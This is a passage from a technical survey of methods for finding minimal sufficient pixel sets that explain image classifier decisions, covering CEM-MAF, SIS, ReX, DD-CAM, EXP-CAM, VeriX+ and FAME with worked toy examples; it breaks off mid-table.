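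For melanoma, one PP kept both black and brown parts of the lesion, which fits the medical description of melanomas as rarely a single solid colour. The 2020 version reports that the PPs for nevi (ordinary moles) contained a single superpixel and attributes this to heavy dataset bias for that class.

If the bias means that most training images were nevi, the network may classify almost any image with little visible content as a nevus. The PP would then effectively be empty, even though it contains one superpixel. The last step of CEM-MAF, as described, can't return fewer than one superpixel because it tests the image only after adding the first. Classifying a fully masked image would settle the question. If the result is still "nevus", the superpixel's content is irrelevant, and there is no reason to study its colour or texture.

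The nevi also lower the average, and "a small part of the image" describes neither them nor the other lesions well. If the average of 66.7 superpixels refers to the ten lesions shown in the paper, three of which are nevi, then the other seven kept about 95 superpixels each, or nearly half the image.

Luss and colleagues see very small PPs as a useful warning. Some faces needed only two superpixels, and they suggest that such cases could identify classifiers that require little relevant information. (In their user study, PNs contributed more to the perceived usefulness of the explanations than PPs did.)

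Their experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes, helps to separate the effect of the superpixels from that of the attribute penalty. To compare CEM-MAF with CEM, the team let it choose individual pixels instead of superpixels. CEM-MAF kept 52 pixels on average for clothes and 39 for shoes, compared with 236 and 240 for LIME. The team concedes that neither CEM's PPs nor CEM-MAF's were visually intuitive. Since the attribute penalty was still in place, it can't explain why the face PPs are readable, but the superpixels probably do.

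### What the segmentation allows

Superpixels make the search much smaller. A 224 × 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so each of 200 superpixels covers about 250 of them, and the number of possible kept sets drops from $2^{50176}$ to $2^{200}$. But the search can only return combinations of the patches it is given. Here are three ways to group the toy pixels:

| Superpixels | Subset-minimal kept sets |
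|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | {1} and {2, 3} |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | {1, 2} |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | {1, 4} and {2, 3} |

The second grouping puts pixels 1 and 2 in the same segment, so a PP that needs only pixel 1 must also include pixel 2. The PP {2, 3} can no longer be found because it crosses a segment boundary. The result is minimal for that segmentation, but a different segmentation of the same photograph can give a different PP.

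This matters most when a classifier relies on something small. Segmentation algorithms group neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which works tolerably well for a cheek or a patch of fur but not for a line of print. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) studied a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. Identification codes printed on the pages reveal the type, a known flaw in the dataset. LIME with ordinary superpixels often obscured the network's reliance on these codes, while LIME with boxes drawn around the text exposed it.

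They also measured an insertion score, which reflects how high the class score is as regions are added back to the page from most to least important. It was 0.764 for text boxes, compared with 0.374 for SLIC and 0.080 for Quickshift, two standard superpixel algorithms.

Some of that gap may have little to do with text. When the team added the rest of the page as one extra removable region, the score for text boxes fell to 0.179, which suggests that the 0.764 depended on leaving the background in place. A 4 × 4 grid that ignores the page's content still beat SLIC, with a score of 0.589, which is a bad sign for superpixels on documents. The experiment tested LIME rather than PPs, but a PP search that uses the same patches would have the same limits.

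A perfect search would never find a larger set with individual pixels than with superpixels, because every combination of superpixels is also a combination of pixels. Real searches are imperfect, and in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (Alkhatib and Lowry, 2025), superpixels gave smaller sets. The paper's method turns a heat map into a sufficient set by keeping everything above a threshold, which is chosen on separate images so that the predicted class stays the same at a rate the user sets, such as 90%. Single pixels produced sparse, fragmented sets, and the superpixel versions were more effective across six datasets.

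A likely reason is that scattered pixels look unlike anything in the training data, while whole patches keep some edges and textures intact. If so, legibility and small size don't always conflict. A patch can be easier for both the reader and the classifier to recognise, even though an ideal search would remove some of its pixels.

### Names for the patches

Rathore and Tadepalli translate their minimal sets of superpixels into names of parts, such as head, wing and beak, so the reader doesn't have to work out what a patch of brown feathers is. People label the parts in a small share of the images, 15% in two of the datasets. For each new photograph, the program finds a similar labelled one and matches the network's internal features between the two to give every superpixel a part name. It then looks for a short list of part combinations that covers as many images of a class as possible.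 These combinations form a set of rules for the whole class, whereas a PP describes only one image.

The names also introduce errors. On average, 84.28% of superpixels received the right name, so if errors are independent, a set of three superpixels has three correct names only about 60% of the time. Even a correct name can mislead, because "head" identifies where the superpixel is, but the network may have responded to its colour or to a bit of sky beside it.

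Rathore and Tadepalli also tried rules about how parts are arranged, such as the head being above the body. They removed relations involving the background because they didn't consider them meaningful. This makes the rules easier to read, but someone who wants to know whether a network uses the sea to recognise seabirds needs those relations.

Other researchers look for sufficient sets of a network's internal features instead of pixels. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) do this in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* because they doubt that people can interpret sufficient pixel sets, though they regard such sets as correct. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) do something similar in *OPTIMUS-Prime* and display the result as a heat map, but for photographs of cats, dogs and birds they needed about 354 of 512 features on average, even with their best search rule.

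Modern image generators could in principle make explanations far more realistic than CEM's autoencoder can. Much of the work with these generators concerns counterfactual images, which change the class and so resemble PNs more than PPs. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes how the field moved from generative adversarial networks and VAEs to diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step. Generative adversarial networks are often unstable to train, and VAEs tend to produce blurry images.

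Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue against using generators to audit a classifier. A generator is a second black box, so it is hard to tell whether a change in the image reflects the classifier or what the generator learned about images. They add that the most realistic image isn't necessarily the most informative. The objection also applies, on a smaller scale, to CEM's autoencoder. When a PP gains a thicker stroke at γ = 100, the thickness comes from what the autoencoder learned about digits.

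Their alternative builds counterfactuals from minimal sufficient pixel sets, which they compute with ReX. To change a brain scan's classification from healthy to tumour, the program finds the most similar scan that the network classifies as showing a tumour and takes the pixel values from that scan's sufficient set. It then gradually shifts a small region of the original scan towards those values until the classification changes. On brain scans and skin lesions, the resulting images stayed closer to the originals than those produced by generative methods.

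Even this method has an optional last step to improve appearance, which uses superpixels to smooth the hard edges of the initially rectangular region. The published algorithm smooths the region after checking that the class has changed, and it doesn't classify the smoothed image again before returning it.

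## Searching for the smallest set of original pixels

CEM lets the brightness of each pixel vary continuously so that gradients can guide the search, but this produces dimmed pixels. Other methods either keep each pixel at its original value or set it to the baseline value. The pixels in the resulting PP look exactly as they do in the image, and the search only has to minimise their number. But an image with $p$ pixels has $2^p$ possible sets of pixels to keep, and there is no gradient to guide the search between them. The methods below can therefore test only a few of these sets, and they differ mainly in which ones they test.

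### Dropping the pixel that matters least

In the year that CEM appeared, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, proposed a search called Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS). It needs only the classifier's output and has two stages:

1. Start with the full image and try removing each pixel by itself. Remove the one whose loss leaves the class with the highest score, and put it on a stack. Repeat with the remaining pixels until none are left.
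2. Start with the blank image and restore pixels from the top of the stack, so that the last one removed comes back first. Stop when the score reaches the threshold.

On the toy image (1, 1, 1, 0), the first stage goes like this:

| Pixel removed | Pixels left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| – | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | none | −2.4 |

The second stage restores pixel 1, reaches 0.6 and stops, so the answer is {1}.

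The result depends on the order of removal. Removing pixel 3 and then pixel 2 leaves {1}, but removing pixel 1 first leaves {2, 3}, which the search cannot reduce further.

SIS avoids this mistake on every linear classifier. Carter and colleagues show that the first set it finds contains the pixels with the largest contributions and that no other set of the same size scores higher, so it is a smallest sufficient set.

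This no longer holds when pixels interact. For example, suppose three pixels are all white and the score is $x_1 + 2x_2x_3 - 0.5$. Removing pixel 1 leaves a score of 1.5, while removing either of the others leaves only 0.5. SIS therefore removes pixel 1 first and returns {2, 3}, although pixel 1 is enough by itself.

Continuing the first stage after the class is lost can help because a neural network's score can recover as more pixels disappear. For one handwritten 9, with a threshold of 0.7, Carter and colleagues compared the set of pixels left when the probability first fell to the threshold with the set left after a complete sweep. The set from the complete sweep was much smaller and still gave the digit a probability of 0.704.

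The complete sweep also guarantees that removing any single pixel from the answer loses the class. When only the answer was left, SIS removed the pixel whose removal lowered the network's confidence in the class least. Even that removal must have lost the class, or the second stage would have stopped one pixel earlier. Removing any other pixel would have lowered the confidence at least as much, so it would have lost the class too.

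The drawback is the amount of computation. The first step classifies $p$ images, the next $p - 1$, and so on, for a total of $p(p+1)/2$. An MNIST digit needs about 308,000 classifications, which a graphics processor can run in large batches. A colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels needs about 4 billion.

### A hundred pixels at a time

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) developed Batched Gradient SIS in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* to make the search practical for photographs. The method replaces the separate tests with a single gradient, which estimates how removing each pixel would change the score. It then removes the $k$ pixels whose removal should leave the score highest and computes a new gradient. A sweep takes about $p/k$ gradients, or roughly 900 for the same photograph with $k = 100$. With this setting, the team's ten graphics processors took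 one to two minutes for a batch of 32 photographs.

The second stage now restores whole blocks, so the result can contain pixels it doesn't need. In the toy case, the gradient estimates changes of −3, −2, −1 and 0 for pixels 1 to 4. With $k = 2$, the method removes pixels 4 and 3 together, then 2 and 1. Restoring the last block gives {1, 2}, which is sufficient, but pixel 2 isn't needed. These estimates are exact because the toy classifier is linear. For a neural network, the gradient describes the effect of dimming a pixel very slightly, which can be a poor predictor of the effect of removing it.

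The choice of algorithm also affects where the kept pixels lie. When Carter, Jain and colleagues ran the gradient version on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 colour photographs, the pixels it kept were mostly near the edges of the images, even with $k = 1$. Plain SIS had produced a different pattern, though both methods' sets passed the same test.

For one network, a ResNet20, the pixels that survived plain SIS longest were concentrated along the bottom border. This might well have led someone to conclude that the network relies on the bottom of the picture. The team suspected that many removals left exactly the same score, so the program's fixed tie-breaking rule determined which pixels survived. When they added random noise of about one millionth to the scores and repeated the search on 1,000 images, the surviving pixels moved towards the centre.

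### Responsibility first, pixels second

ReX, the tool behind the kept sets of 5% to 25% reported earlier, starts with large regions and works down. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, base it on the theory of actual causality, which defines when one event caused another in a particular case. Each pixel is a variable with two values, visible and masked, and an explanation is a subset-minimal PP. The search for one has these steps:

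1. Divide the image at random into four parts.
2. Mask every combination of parts and classify the results.
3. Give each part a responsibility score, based on how few other parts it needs to produce the class.
4. Divide the parts of the successful combinations into smaller ones and repeat.
5. Start again with a new random division, 20 times by default, and combine the scores into one map.
6. Add pixels to the blank image in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

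*You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives an example of the scores. A part that is sufficient by itself has a responsibility of 1. If the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each gets 1/5. A part with no influence gets 0, and ReX stops examining it. In the toy image, with each pixel as a part, pixel 1 gets 1, pixels 2 and 3 get 1/2, and pixel 4 gets 0. Step 6 then adds pixel 1 and stops.

Repeating the process with different divisions helps to break ties. Suppose the constant in the toy score is −3.4, so that the subset-minimal sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. With single pixels as parts, pixels 1, 2 and 3 all have a responsibility of 1/2. Adding them in the order 2, 3, 1 would restore all three, one more than necessary. A stripped-down version of ReX that divides the image into two parts, without subdividing them further, does better:

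| Division | What is sufficient | Responsibility of pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | the first part | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | the first part | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | only both together | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.83, 0.5, 0.5, 0.17 |

Pixel 1 now comes first, and adding either pixel 2 or pixel 3 completes a set of two.

In their work on medical images, Kelly and colleagues put the number of classifications on the order of $2^s nN$, where $s$ is the number of parts per division, $n$ the number of pixels and $N$ the number of starting divisions. With the default settings and a 224 × 224 photograph, this comes to 16 million, compared with 1.3 billion for SIS. Real runs seem to need far fewer, presumably because many parts drop out early. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*,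 report about six seconds per image for a ResNet50.

ReX's main weakness is that it fixes the ranking before it starts adding pixels, so it may add a pixel that duplicates one already in the set. SIS instead re-examines the remaining pixels after every removal. As with CEM-MAF, only the last pixel ReX adds is certain to be necessary within the set.

The last step, however, works with any ranking, including one from a heat map. Methods can therefore be compared by having each add pixels in its own order until the class returns, a comparison that was missing for CEM-MAF. Kelly and Chockler ran it on three networks and three datasets. ReX needed about 4% of the image on average and LIME about 14%. Grad-CAM needed only 5% on the ResNet50 but 61% on Swin-T, a transformer. So the quality of a heat map as a starting point for a PP can vary greatly between architectures.

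### Keeping several candidates

SIS and ReX follow a single path, so an early choice can prevent them from finding a smaller set. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several candidates. At each step, it extends every candidate by one unit and keeps the best few results.

Suppose the search keeps the two best unfinished sets of toy pixels. In the first round, {1} passes and is recorded as an answer, while {2} and {3} are the best remaining sets. In the second round, both can grow into {2, 3}, which also passes. The search has now found both subset-minimal sets. A beam of one would have kept only {2}, which also leads to {2, 3}, but with more pixels the single best candidate can easily be a dead end.

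With tens of thousands of pixels, even one round of the search takes a lot of computation, so methods usually search over groups of pixels instead. Rathore and Tadepalli use beam search to collect as many sufficient sets of superpixels as they can for each photograph, following earlier work that used a grid of square patches.

### Borrowing a method from software debugging

Programmers face a similar problem when a long input file crashes a program and they want the shortest part that still crashes it. Delta debugging solves it by discarding large chunks first and smaller ones only when necessary. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to image classifiers, preserving the network's decision instead of the crash.

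Khadka and colleagues remove units inside the network by setting them to zero, which they regard as a more natural baseline than any pixel colour because zero already means "no activation". In a convolutional network, the units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which records where in the image a learned pattern occurs. In a vision transformer, they are the patch tokens that enter the last block.

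Their example has eight units, of which only 2 and 4 are necessary:

1. Remove units 1–4, which loses the class, then units 5–8 instead, which doesn't. Discard 5–8.
2. Remove 1 and 2, then 3 and 4. Both attempts lose the class, so switch to single units.
3. Remove unit 1, which the class survives. Discard it and return to larger groups.
4. Remove 2 and 3 together, then 4. Both attempts fail, so try single units again and discard unit 3.
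5. Remove 2, then 4. Both attempts fail, so return {2, 4}.

This takes 11 tests. Trying each unit once would have taken eight, so grouping saves tests only when there are many units and few are necessary. The number of tests for $M$ units is on the order of $M \log M$ in favourable cases and $M^2$ in the worst case.

The search ends only after it has tested removing each unit in the current set and found that none can be removed on its own. Khadka and colleagues call such a set "1-minimal".

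For networks like ResNet-50, whose last feature maps each add independently to the class scores, they use a faster version that tests every unit once. They state that it gives the same guarantee, but as described it doesn't, because some units lower the class score. In the toy classifier, for example, the image (1, 1, 1, 0.5), with pixel 4 half bright, scores 1.6. Going through the pixels in order, the method keeps pixel 1, keeps pixel 2 because the score without it would be −0.4, then drops pixels 3 and 4 and returns {1, 2}. But pixel 2 was necessary only while pixel 4 was lowering the score, and {1} is now enough. A second pass over the remaining units would catch this.

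DD-CAM's sets are also not PPs in the sense used so far, because they contain no pixels. Each feature map covers the whole image, and by the last block of a transformer, every token contains information from other patches. DD-CAM also always keeps the class token, a summary token that the network uses for its final decision and that contains information from all the patches. For display, DD-CAM combines the selected units into a heat map and enlarges it to the size of the image. The guarantee applies to the units, so the pixels under the bright area of the map may not be sufficient.

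### Training a network to draw the mask

Suhail and colleagues designed EXP-CAM to match a classifier's confidence as well as its label. It uses gradients again but avoids dimming pixels. For each image, it trains a small network from scratch to produce a mask value $m$ for every pixel. One penalty sums $m - m^2$ over the pixels, a quantity that is zero when $m$ is 0 or 1 and largest halfway between. A second penalises the total area of the mask, and a third penalises differences between neighbouring mask values so that the kept pixels form patches instead of specks.

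The mask must also keep or remove each pixel completely when the classifier sees the image, so the program rounds the mask's values to 0 or 1. Rounding has no useful gradient, so during training the program calculates gradients as if the rounding step weren't there. A further term penalises the mask if the classifier no longer predicts the class when the removed pixels are filled with random noise.

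On MNIST, with a three-layer convolutional network, the masks kept about 1–2% of the pixels (8 to 16 out of 784) while preserving the predicted label and its confidence.

The size of these masks depends heavily on the settings. The loss has seven weights, and in the MNIST experiment the weight on area was 100, compared with 4 on the term that preserves the label. When Suhail and colleagues left out the area penalty for a photograph of a dog, the mask grew to cover the whole animal. The weights also differ between photographs in their examples, so a smaller mask for one image doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier needed less of that image. The researchers leave formal guarantees of minimality to future work.

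### What "approximately minimal" means

Testing whether a set of pixels is sufficient takes one run of the classifier. Showing that the set is also subset-minimal requires ruling out every smaller set inside it. In Kelly and Chockler's tests, the sets ReX found averaged 2,173 pixels, and a set of that size has $2^{2173}$ subsets.

According to Kelly and Chockler, deciding whether a given set is a minimal sufficient explanation is co-NP-complete. If the answer is no, a smaller set that also works is a short proof. No short proof is known for a yes, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. An earlier paper on ReX by Kelly and colleagues gives a harder class, DP, because it uses a more general definition of explanation. Finding a minimum set is NP-hard, and computing the exact responsibility ranking is also intractable, so ReX approximates both.

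The problem would be easy if classifiers were monotone, meaning that once a set of pixels was sufficient for the original class, restoring more of the image could never change the predicted class. One could then check whether a sufficient set was minimal by removing each pixel on its own. If every removal changed the class, no smaller subset could be sufficient, because any such subset could be expanded to the full set minus one pixel, which would then also be sufficient.

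Image classifiers aren't monotone. Kelly and Chockler show a set of pixels that ResNet50 classifies as a ladybug, as it does the full photograph. Restoring 10 more pixels (the paper's main text gives 20) changes the class to newt.

A set can therefore pass every one-pixel test and still be far from minimal. Suppose an image of three white pixels has the score $x_1 - 2|x_2 - x_3| - 0.5$. The full image scores 0.5, and removing any one pixel makes the score negative. But pixels 2 and 3 cancel each other out, so removing both leaves the score at 0.5. SIS returns all three pixels. Delta debugging could find pixel 1 alone if it happened to put pixels 2 and 3 in the same group.

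So "approximately minimal" means something different for each method:

| Method | Units | What is certain about the result |
|---|---|---|
| SIS | pixels | Sufficient, and no single pixel can go |
| Batched Gradient SIS | blocks of pixels | Sufficient |
| ReX | pixels | Sufficient, and the last pixel added can't go |
| Beam search (Rathore and Tadepalli) | superpixels | Keeps more than 90% of the original score |
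| DD-CAM, full version | feature maps or tokens | Sufficient, and no single unit can go |
| EXP-CAM | pixels | Nothing, though the loss rewards both properties |

ReX's sets average 3% to 5% of the image, and Chockler and colleagues say they are very close to minimal on real images. Their small size doesn't establish this, because a set covering 4% of a photograph might contain another sufficient set covering 0.5%. Running SIS on the pixels that ReX keeps would provide the stronger guarantee. For 2,173 pixels this takes about 2.4 million classifications, a tiny fraction of what SIS needs for the whole photograph.

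### One image, several sufficient sets

The toy image has two PPs with no pixel in common, and real images often have several such PPs. To find them, SIS permanently masks each set it finds and searches the remaining pixels, stopping when they no longer get the class. In the toy case, it finds {1}, then {2, 3}, and stops because pixel 4 alone scores −2.4. For the earlier score $x_1 + 2x_2x_3 - 0.5$, it finds {2, 3} first and {1} second, so the first set it finds isn't always the smallest.

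Carter and colleagues call the resulting collection "complete" because the pixels outside it are not sufficient for the class. The collection can still omit many sufficient sets, since its members cannot overlap. With the constant −3.4, the toy image has two subset-minimal sets, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, but SIS reports only one because both contain pixel 1.

This restriction greatly reduces the number of sets. If an image had 100 interchangeable pixels and any ten were enough, it would have about 17 trillion subset-minimal sets, but at most ten could be chosen without overlap.

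The number of sets found depends on the data. In one beer review, Carter and colleagues found three separate groups of words, each enough for a network to predict a high aroma rating. For DNA sequences, they generally found only one set per example. Rathore and Tadepalli show three sets of superpixels for one photograph of a bird (a bee-eater). ReX can also find several sets in one photograph, but Kelly and colleagues report that this never happened with their brain scans and images of skin lesions. The searches used different rules, so these counts aren't directly comparable, but it seems plausible that a scan with one tumour contains less duplicate evidence than a photograph of a whole bird.

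A pertinent positive is one sufficient reason for the decision, and there may be others. If the pertinent positives for two similar photographs of a bird show the wing in one and the beak in the other, this doesn't prove that the network treats the photographs differently, because the search may have reached a different sufficient set first.

### Necessary and complete sets

Having several reasons raises the question of which pixels the decision can't do without. Kelly and Chockler define three kinds of explanation, all relative to a fixed baseline:

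- A *sufficient* explanation is a subset-minimal PP.
- A *necessary* explanation is a minimal set whose masking changes the class when everything else stays.
- A *complete* explanation is a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary.

They also define a *1-complete* explanation, which is complete and has the same confidence as the full image. Here are all four for the toy image, with both constants:

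| | Constant −2.4 | Constant −3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | {1}, {2, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
| Necessary | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1}, {2, 3} |
| Complete | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | {1, 2}, {1, 3} |
| 1-complete | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |

The first two rows swap when the constant changes. With −2.4, changing the class requires damaging both PPs, as before. With −3.4, both PPs contain pixel 1, so masking that pixel is enough. Both lists are needed to show whether the evidence is redundant.

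Deciding whether a set is a necessary or complete explanation is co-NP-complete too, so Kelly and Chockler again use ReX's ranking. Their program adds pixels to a blank image while removing the same pixels from the original. It stops when the classifier assigns the original class to the first image with enough confidence and no longer assigns it to the second. To get a 1-complete set, the program then adds more pixels until the confidence matches that for the original image to four decimal places.

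On average, sufficient sets took up about 4% of the image and 1-complete sets about 53%. The gap was wider for a photograph of a washbasin, where the sufficient set was very small and the 1-complete set covered 82% of the image. The ResNet50 gave the full image a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient set only 0.04. The complete set reached 0.757, and the network classified the remaining pixels as a toilet seat.

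A 1-complete set can include pixels with little or no responsibility, so the 53% does not mean that the networks use half of every picture. In the washbasin photograph, the complete set already gave higher confidence than the original, so the program had to bring the confidence down. In such cases it adds low-responsibility pixels until the confidence happens to match, and the size of the set partly measures how long this takes. The results for other rankings support this reading. LIME and Grad-CAM needed 54% and 59% for 1-complete sets, nearly the same as ReX, although their sufficient sets were much larger on average.

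## Sets that hold the decision whatever the other pixels are

A stricter definition of sufficiency does without a baseline. It requires the class to survive every value that the other pixels could take. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains all the images we allow, a kept set $S$ has robust sufficiency when

$$\arg\max_c f_c(z) = \arg\max_c f_c(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in \mathcal{D} \text{ with } z_i = x_i \text{ for all } i \in S$$

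A subset-minimal set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take is called an abductive explanation, after "abduction", which means reasoning from an observation to what would account for it. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that diagnoses flu in a 40-year-old patient who weighs 70 kg, sneezes and has a headache. Sneezing and headache explain the diagnosis if the network predicts flu for every possible weight and age. For CEM's flu patient, an abductive explanation might also have to list the absence of sputum and chills.

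Suppose each pixel in the toy classifier's input can take any value from 0 to 1. For the image (1, 1, 1, 0), the worst value is black for pixels 1 to 3 and white for pixel 4, so freeing the four pixels can lower the score of 3.6 by 3, 2, 1 and 4 respectively.

| Kept set | Score, all else black | Lowest score, all else free |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 0.6 | −3.4 |
| {2, 3} | 0.6 | −3.4 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 3.6 | −0.4 |
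| {2, 4} | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| {1, 4} | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Neither PP guarantees the decision, because pixel 4 could be bright. Even fixing all three bright pixels doesn't guarantee it. The abductive explanations are {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, and both fix pixel 4 at black. CEM reports that black pixel separately, as the PN, but here it is part of both sufficient sets.

The same holds for any classifier when the pixels can take their full range. A PN changes the class, so a robust set must fix at least one pixel that the PN alters. More generally, it must contain a pixel from every group whose change could flip the class. For the toy image, the smallest such groups are {4}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and the only minimal sets that contain a pixel from each are {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}.

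The empty PP also disappears. For the image (0, 1, 0, 0), the explanation is now {1, 3}, two black pixels that would count towards class A if they were lit. That seems a much better reason for classifying the image as B than no pixels.

### How a verifier tests a set

Running the classifier once can't establish robust sufficiency, since even a single free pixel can take infinitely many values. A verifier instead searches for a counterexample, an allowed image that matches the original on the kept set but on which another class scores at least as high as the original class. If it proves that none exists, the set is sufficient.

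Most networks in this literature use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function and easy to check. The difficulty is that $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. Gomes and colleagues describe each unit by linear inequalities and a variable that is either 0 or 1, then use a mixed-integer solver to search for an image that changes the class. Other verifiers use branch and bound, which calculates a lower bound on the original class's lead and, if that bound isn't positive, splits the problem into two cases, with a chosen unit on or off. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, but that verifiers have improved rapidly in recent years.

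Bounds that are quick to compute can avoid much of the exact search. Interval arithmetic works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit could have. If the original class leads even in the worst combination of these values, the set is sufficient. If it doesn't, the set may still be sufficient, because the intervals may be too wide. Suppose two units both copy pixel 1, which can vary from 0 to 1, and the score is the first unit minus the second plus 0.5. The score is always 0.5, but interval arithmetic treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5. Gomes and colleagues try intervals first and call the solver only when the intervals can't show that a set is sufficient, which cut the time for an explanation by up to 89%.

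### Freeing pixels one at a time

The standard search starts with every pixel fixed and checks each one once. It frees a pixel if the verifier proves that the class stays the same, and otherwise leaves it fixed. In the toy case, checking the pixels in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 frees only pixel 1 and returns {2, 3, 4}. Checking them in the order 3, 2, 1, 4 frees pixels 3 and 2 and returns {1, 4}.

If the verifier settles every test, one pass over the pixels guarantees a subset-minimal set. The baseline searches had no such guarantee because restoring more of an image could change its class, as when ten more pixels changed the prediction from ladybug to newt. Under robust sufficiency, a sufficient set stays sufficient when pixels are added, because the free pixels could already take their original values. A pixel that the search couldn't free early on therefore can't become free later, when even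 more of the others vary. Each test takes more computation than a baseline test, but one per pixel is enough, whereas proving a set subset-minimal against a baseline is usually infeasible.

Finding a minimum set is still much harder. For ordinary networks it can take exponentially many tests, according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026). The paper identifies an exception: networks that process each feature separately and then add up the results. For these networks, one can sort the features by how far each could lower the score, then free as many as possible, starting with those that could lower it least. The toy classifier has this form, which is why the order 3, 2, 1, 4 led to the minimum. Convolutional networks don't have this form, because a pixel's effect depends on its neighbours.

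Pixels that pass when tested separately can't always be freed together, so the search can't save time by testing them all in parallel and freeing every one that passes. In the toy image, pixels 1, 2 and 3 all pass, with lowest scores of 0.6, 1.6 and 2.6, but freeing pixels 1 and 2 together can lower the score to −1.4, because each pixel was tested with the others held at their original values. The search can safely use parallel tests to decide which pixels to fix. If freeing pixel 4 alone can lose the class, freeing it along with others can too, so the search can fix all such pixels at once.

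*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster search called VeriX+. It tries to free a whole batch of pixels with one test and halves the batch if the test fails. It also checks the most probable rival classes first, since these are the most likely to produce a counterexample. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, these changes cut the time per image from 439 to 46 seconds without changing the answers. VeriX+ also orders the pixels by how far each alone could lower the class's score. For a network that recognises traffic signs, this reduced the average explanation from 569 to 356 pixels.

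### Why the guarantees usually stop at ε

Letting the other features take any value makes more sense for a patient's age than for a pixel. If most pixels of a handwritten 3 were free, they could close its two loops and make it an 8, so the explanation would have to fix most of the places where a stroke could go. Wu and colleagues remark that unbounded changes can make explanations too coarse to be useful. Work on images therefore usually allows each free pixel to move by at most a small amount ε:

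$$\mathcal{D} = \{z : |z_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i\}$$

For brightness between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues use ε = 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on traffic signs. The toy image shows how much depends on this number:

| ε | Subset-minimal robust sets |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | the empty set |
| 0.5 | {1}, {4} and {2, 3} |
| 0.7 | {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4} |
| 1 | {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4} |

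At ε = 0.3, no allowed change alters the class, so no pixel needs to be fixed. Wu and colleagues leave such images out of their averages. At ε = 0.5, {4} is sufficient because the three bright pixels, though free to vary, stay at least half as bright as before. Against a black baseline, {4} gets class B. An ε-bounded explanation thus need not be a PP, because it never removes the rest of the image. It only shows which pixels must stay fixed while the rest vary by at most ε.

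### FAME: freeing pixels in batches

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, found a safe way to free many pixels at once without choosing an order first. A verifier called CROWN gives them a linear bound for each rival class $i$:

$$f_i(z) - f_c(z) \leq W^i \cdot z + w^i \quad \text{for every allowed } z$$

where $c$ is the original class. Let the budget $B_i = -(W^i \cdot x + w^i)$ be the lead that this bound guarantees on the unaltered image. Let the cost $c_{ij}$ be the most that pixel $j$ could add to the right-hand side within its range. Then it is safe to free a set $A$ if

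$$\sum_{j \in A} c_{ij} \leq B_i \quad \text{for every rival } i$$

The sum accounts for all the pixels in $A$ taking their worst values together, which the separate tests did not. The bound is exact for the toy classifier because it is linear. When pixels can take any value in their full range, the limit on the sum is 3.6, and pixels 1 to 4 contribute 3, 2, 1 and 4. The largest set that fits within the limit is pixels 2 and 3, which leaves {1, 4} as the set that holds the decision.

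With more than one rival, freeing as many pixels as possible is a knapsack problem with several budgets, which is again NP-hard. FAME uses a greedy rule. It finds the largest share of any one budget that each pixel would use, then frees the pixel for which that share is smallest. In an example from the paper, two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20. Pixel 1 uses 2 and 8, pixel 2 uses 7 and 4, and pixel 3 uses 3 and 3. Their largest shares are 40%, 70% and 30%, so the rule frees pixel 3 first. It then frees pixel 1, which brings the totals to 5 and 11. It can't free pixel 2 as well, because the first total would rise to 12, over the budget of 10.

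FAME's weak point is its bounds, which can be so loose when CROWN computes them with all the pixels allowed to vary that the budget is negative and FAME can't free any pixels. FAME therefore computes the bounds for images in which at most $m$ pixels differ from the original, and tries different values of $m$. After freeing a batch, it computes new bounds for images in which that batch and at most $m$ other pixels vary, and repeats this until it can't free another batch. It then tests the remaining pixels individually. An optional last step runs VeriX+ with an exact solver on the pixels FAME hasn't freed.

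Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four small networks from the VeriX+ team. The table gives the average number of features per explanation and the time per image. I added the figures from the VeriX+ paper for the same networks and ε.

| Network | VeriX+, FAME paper | FAME with exact step | VeriX+, own paper |
|---|---|---|---|
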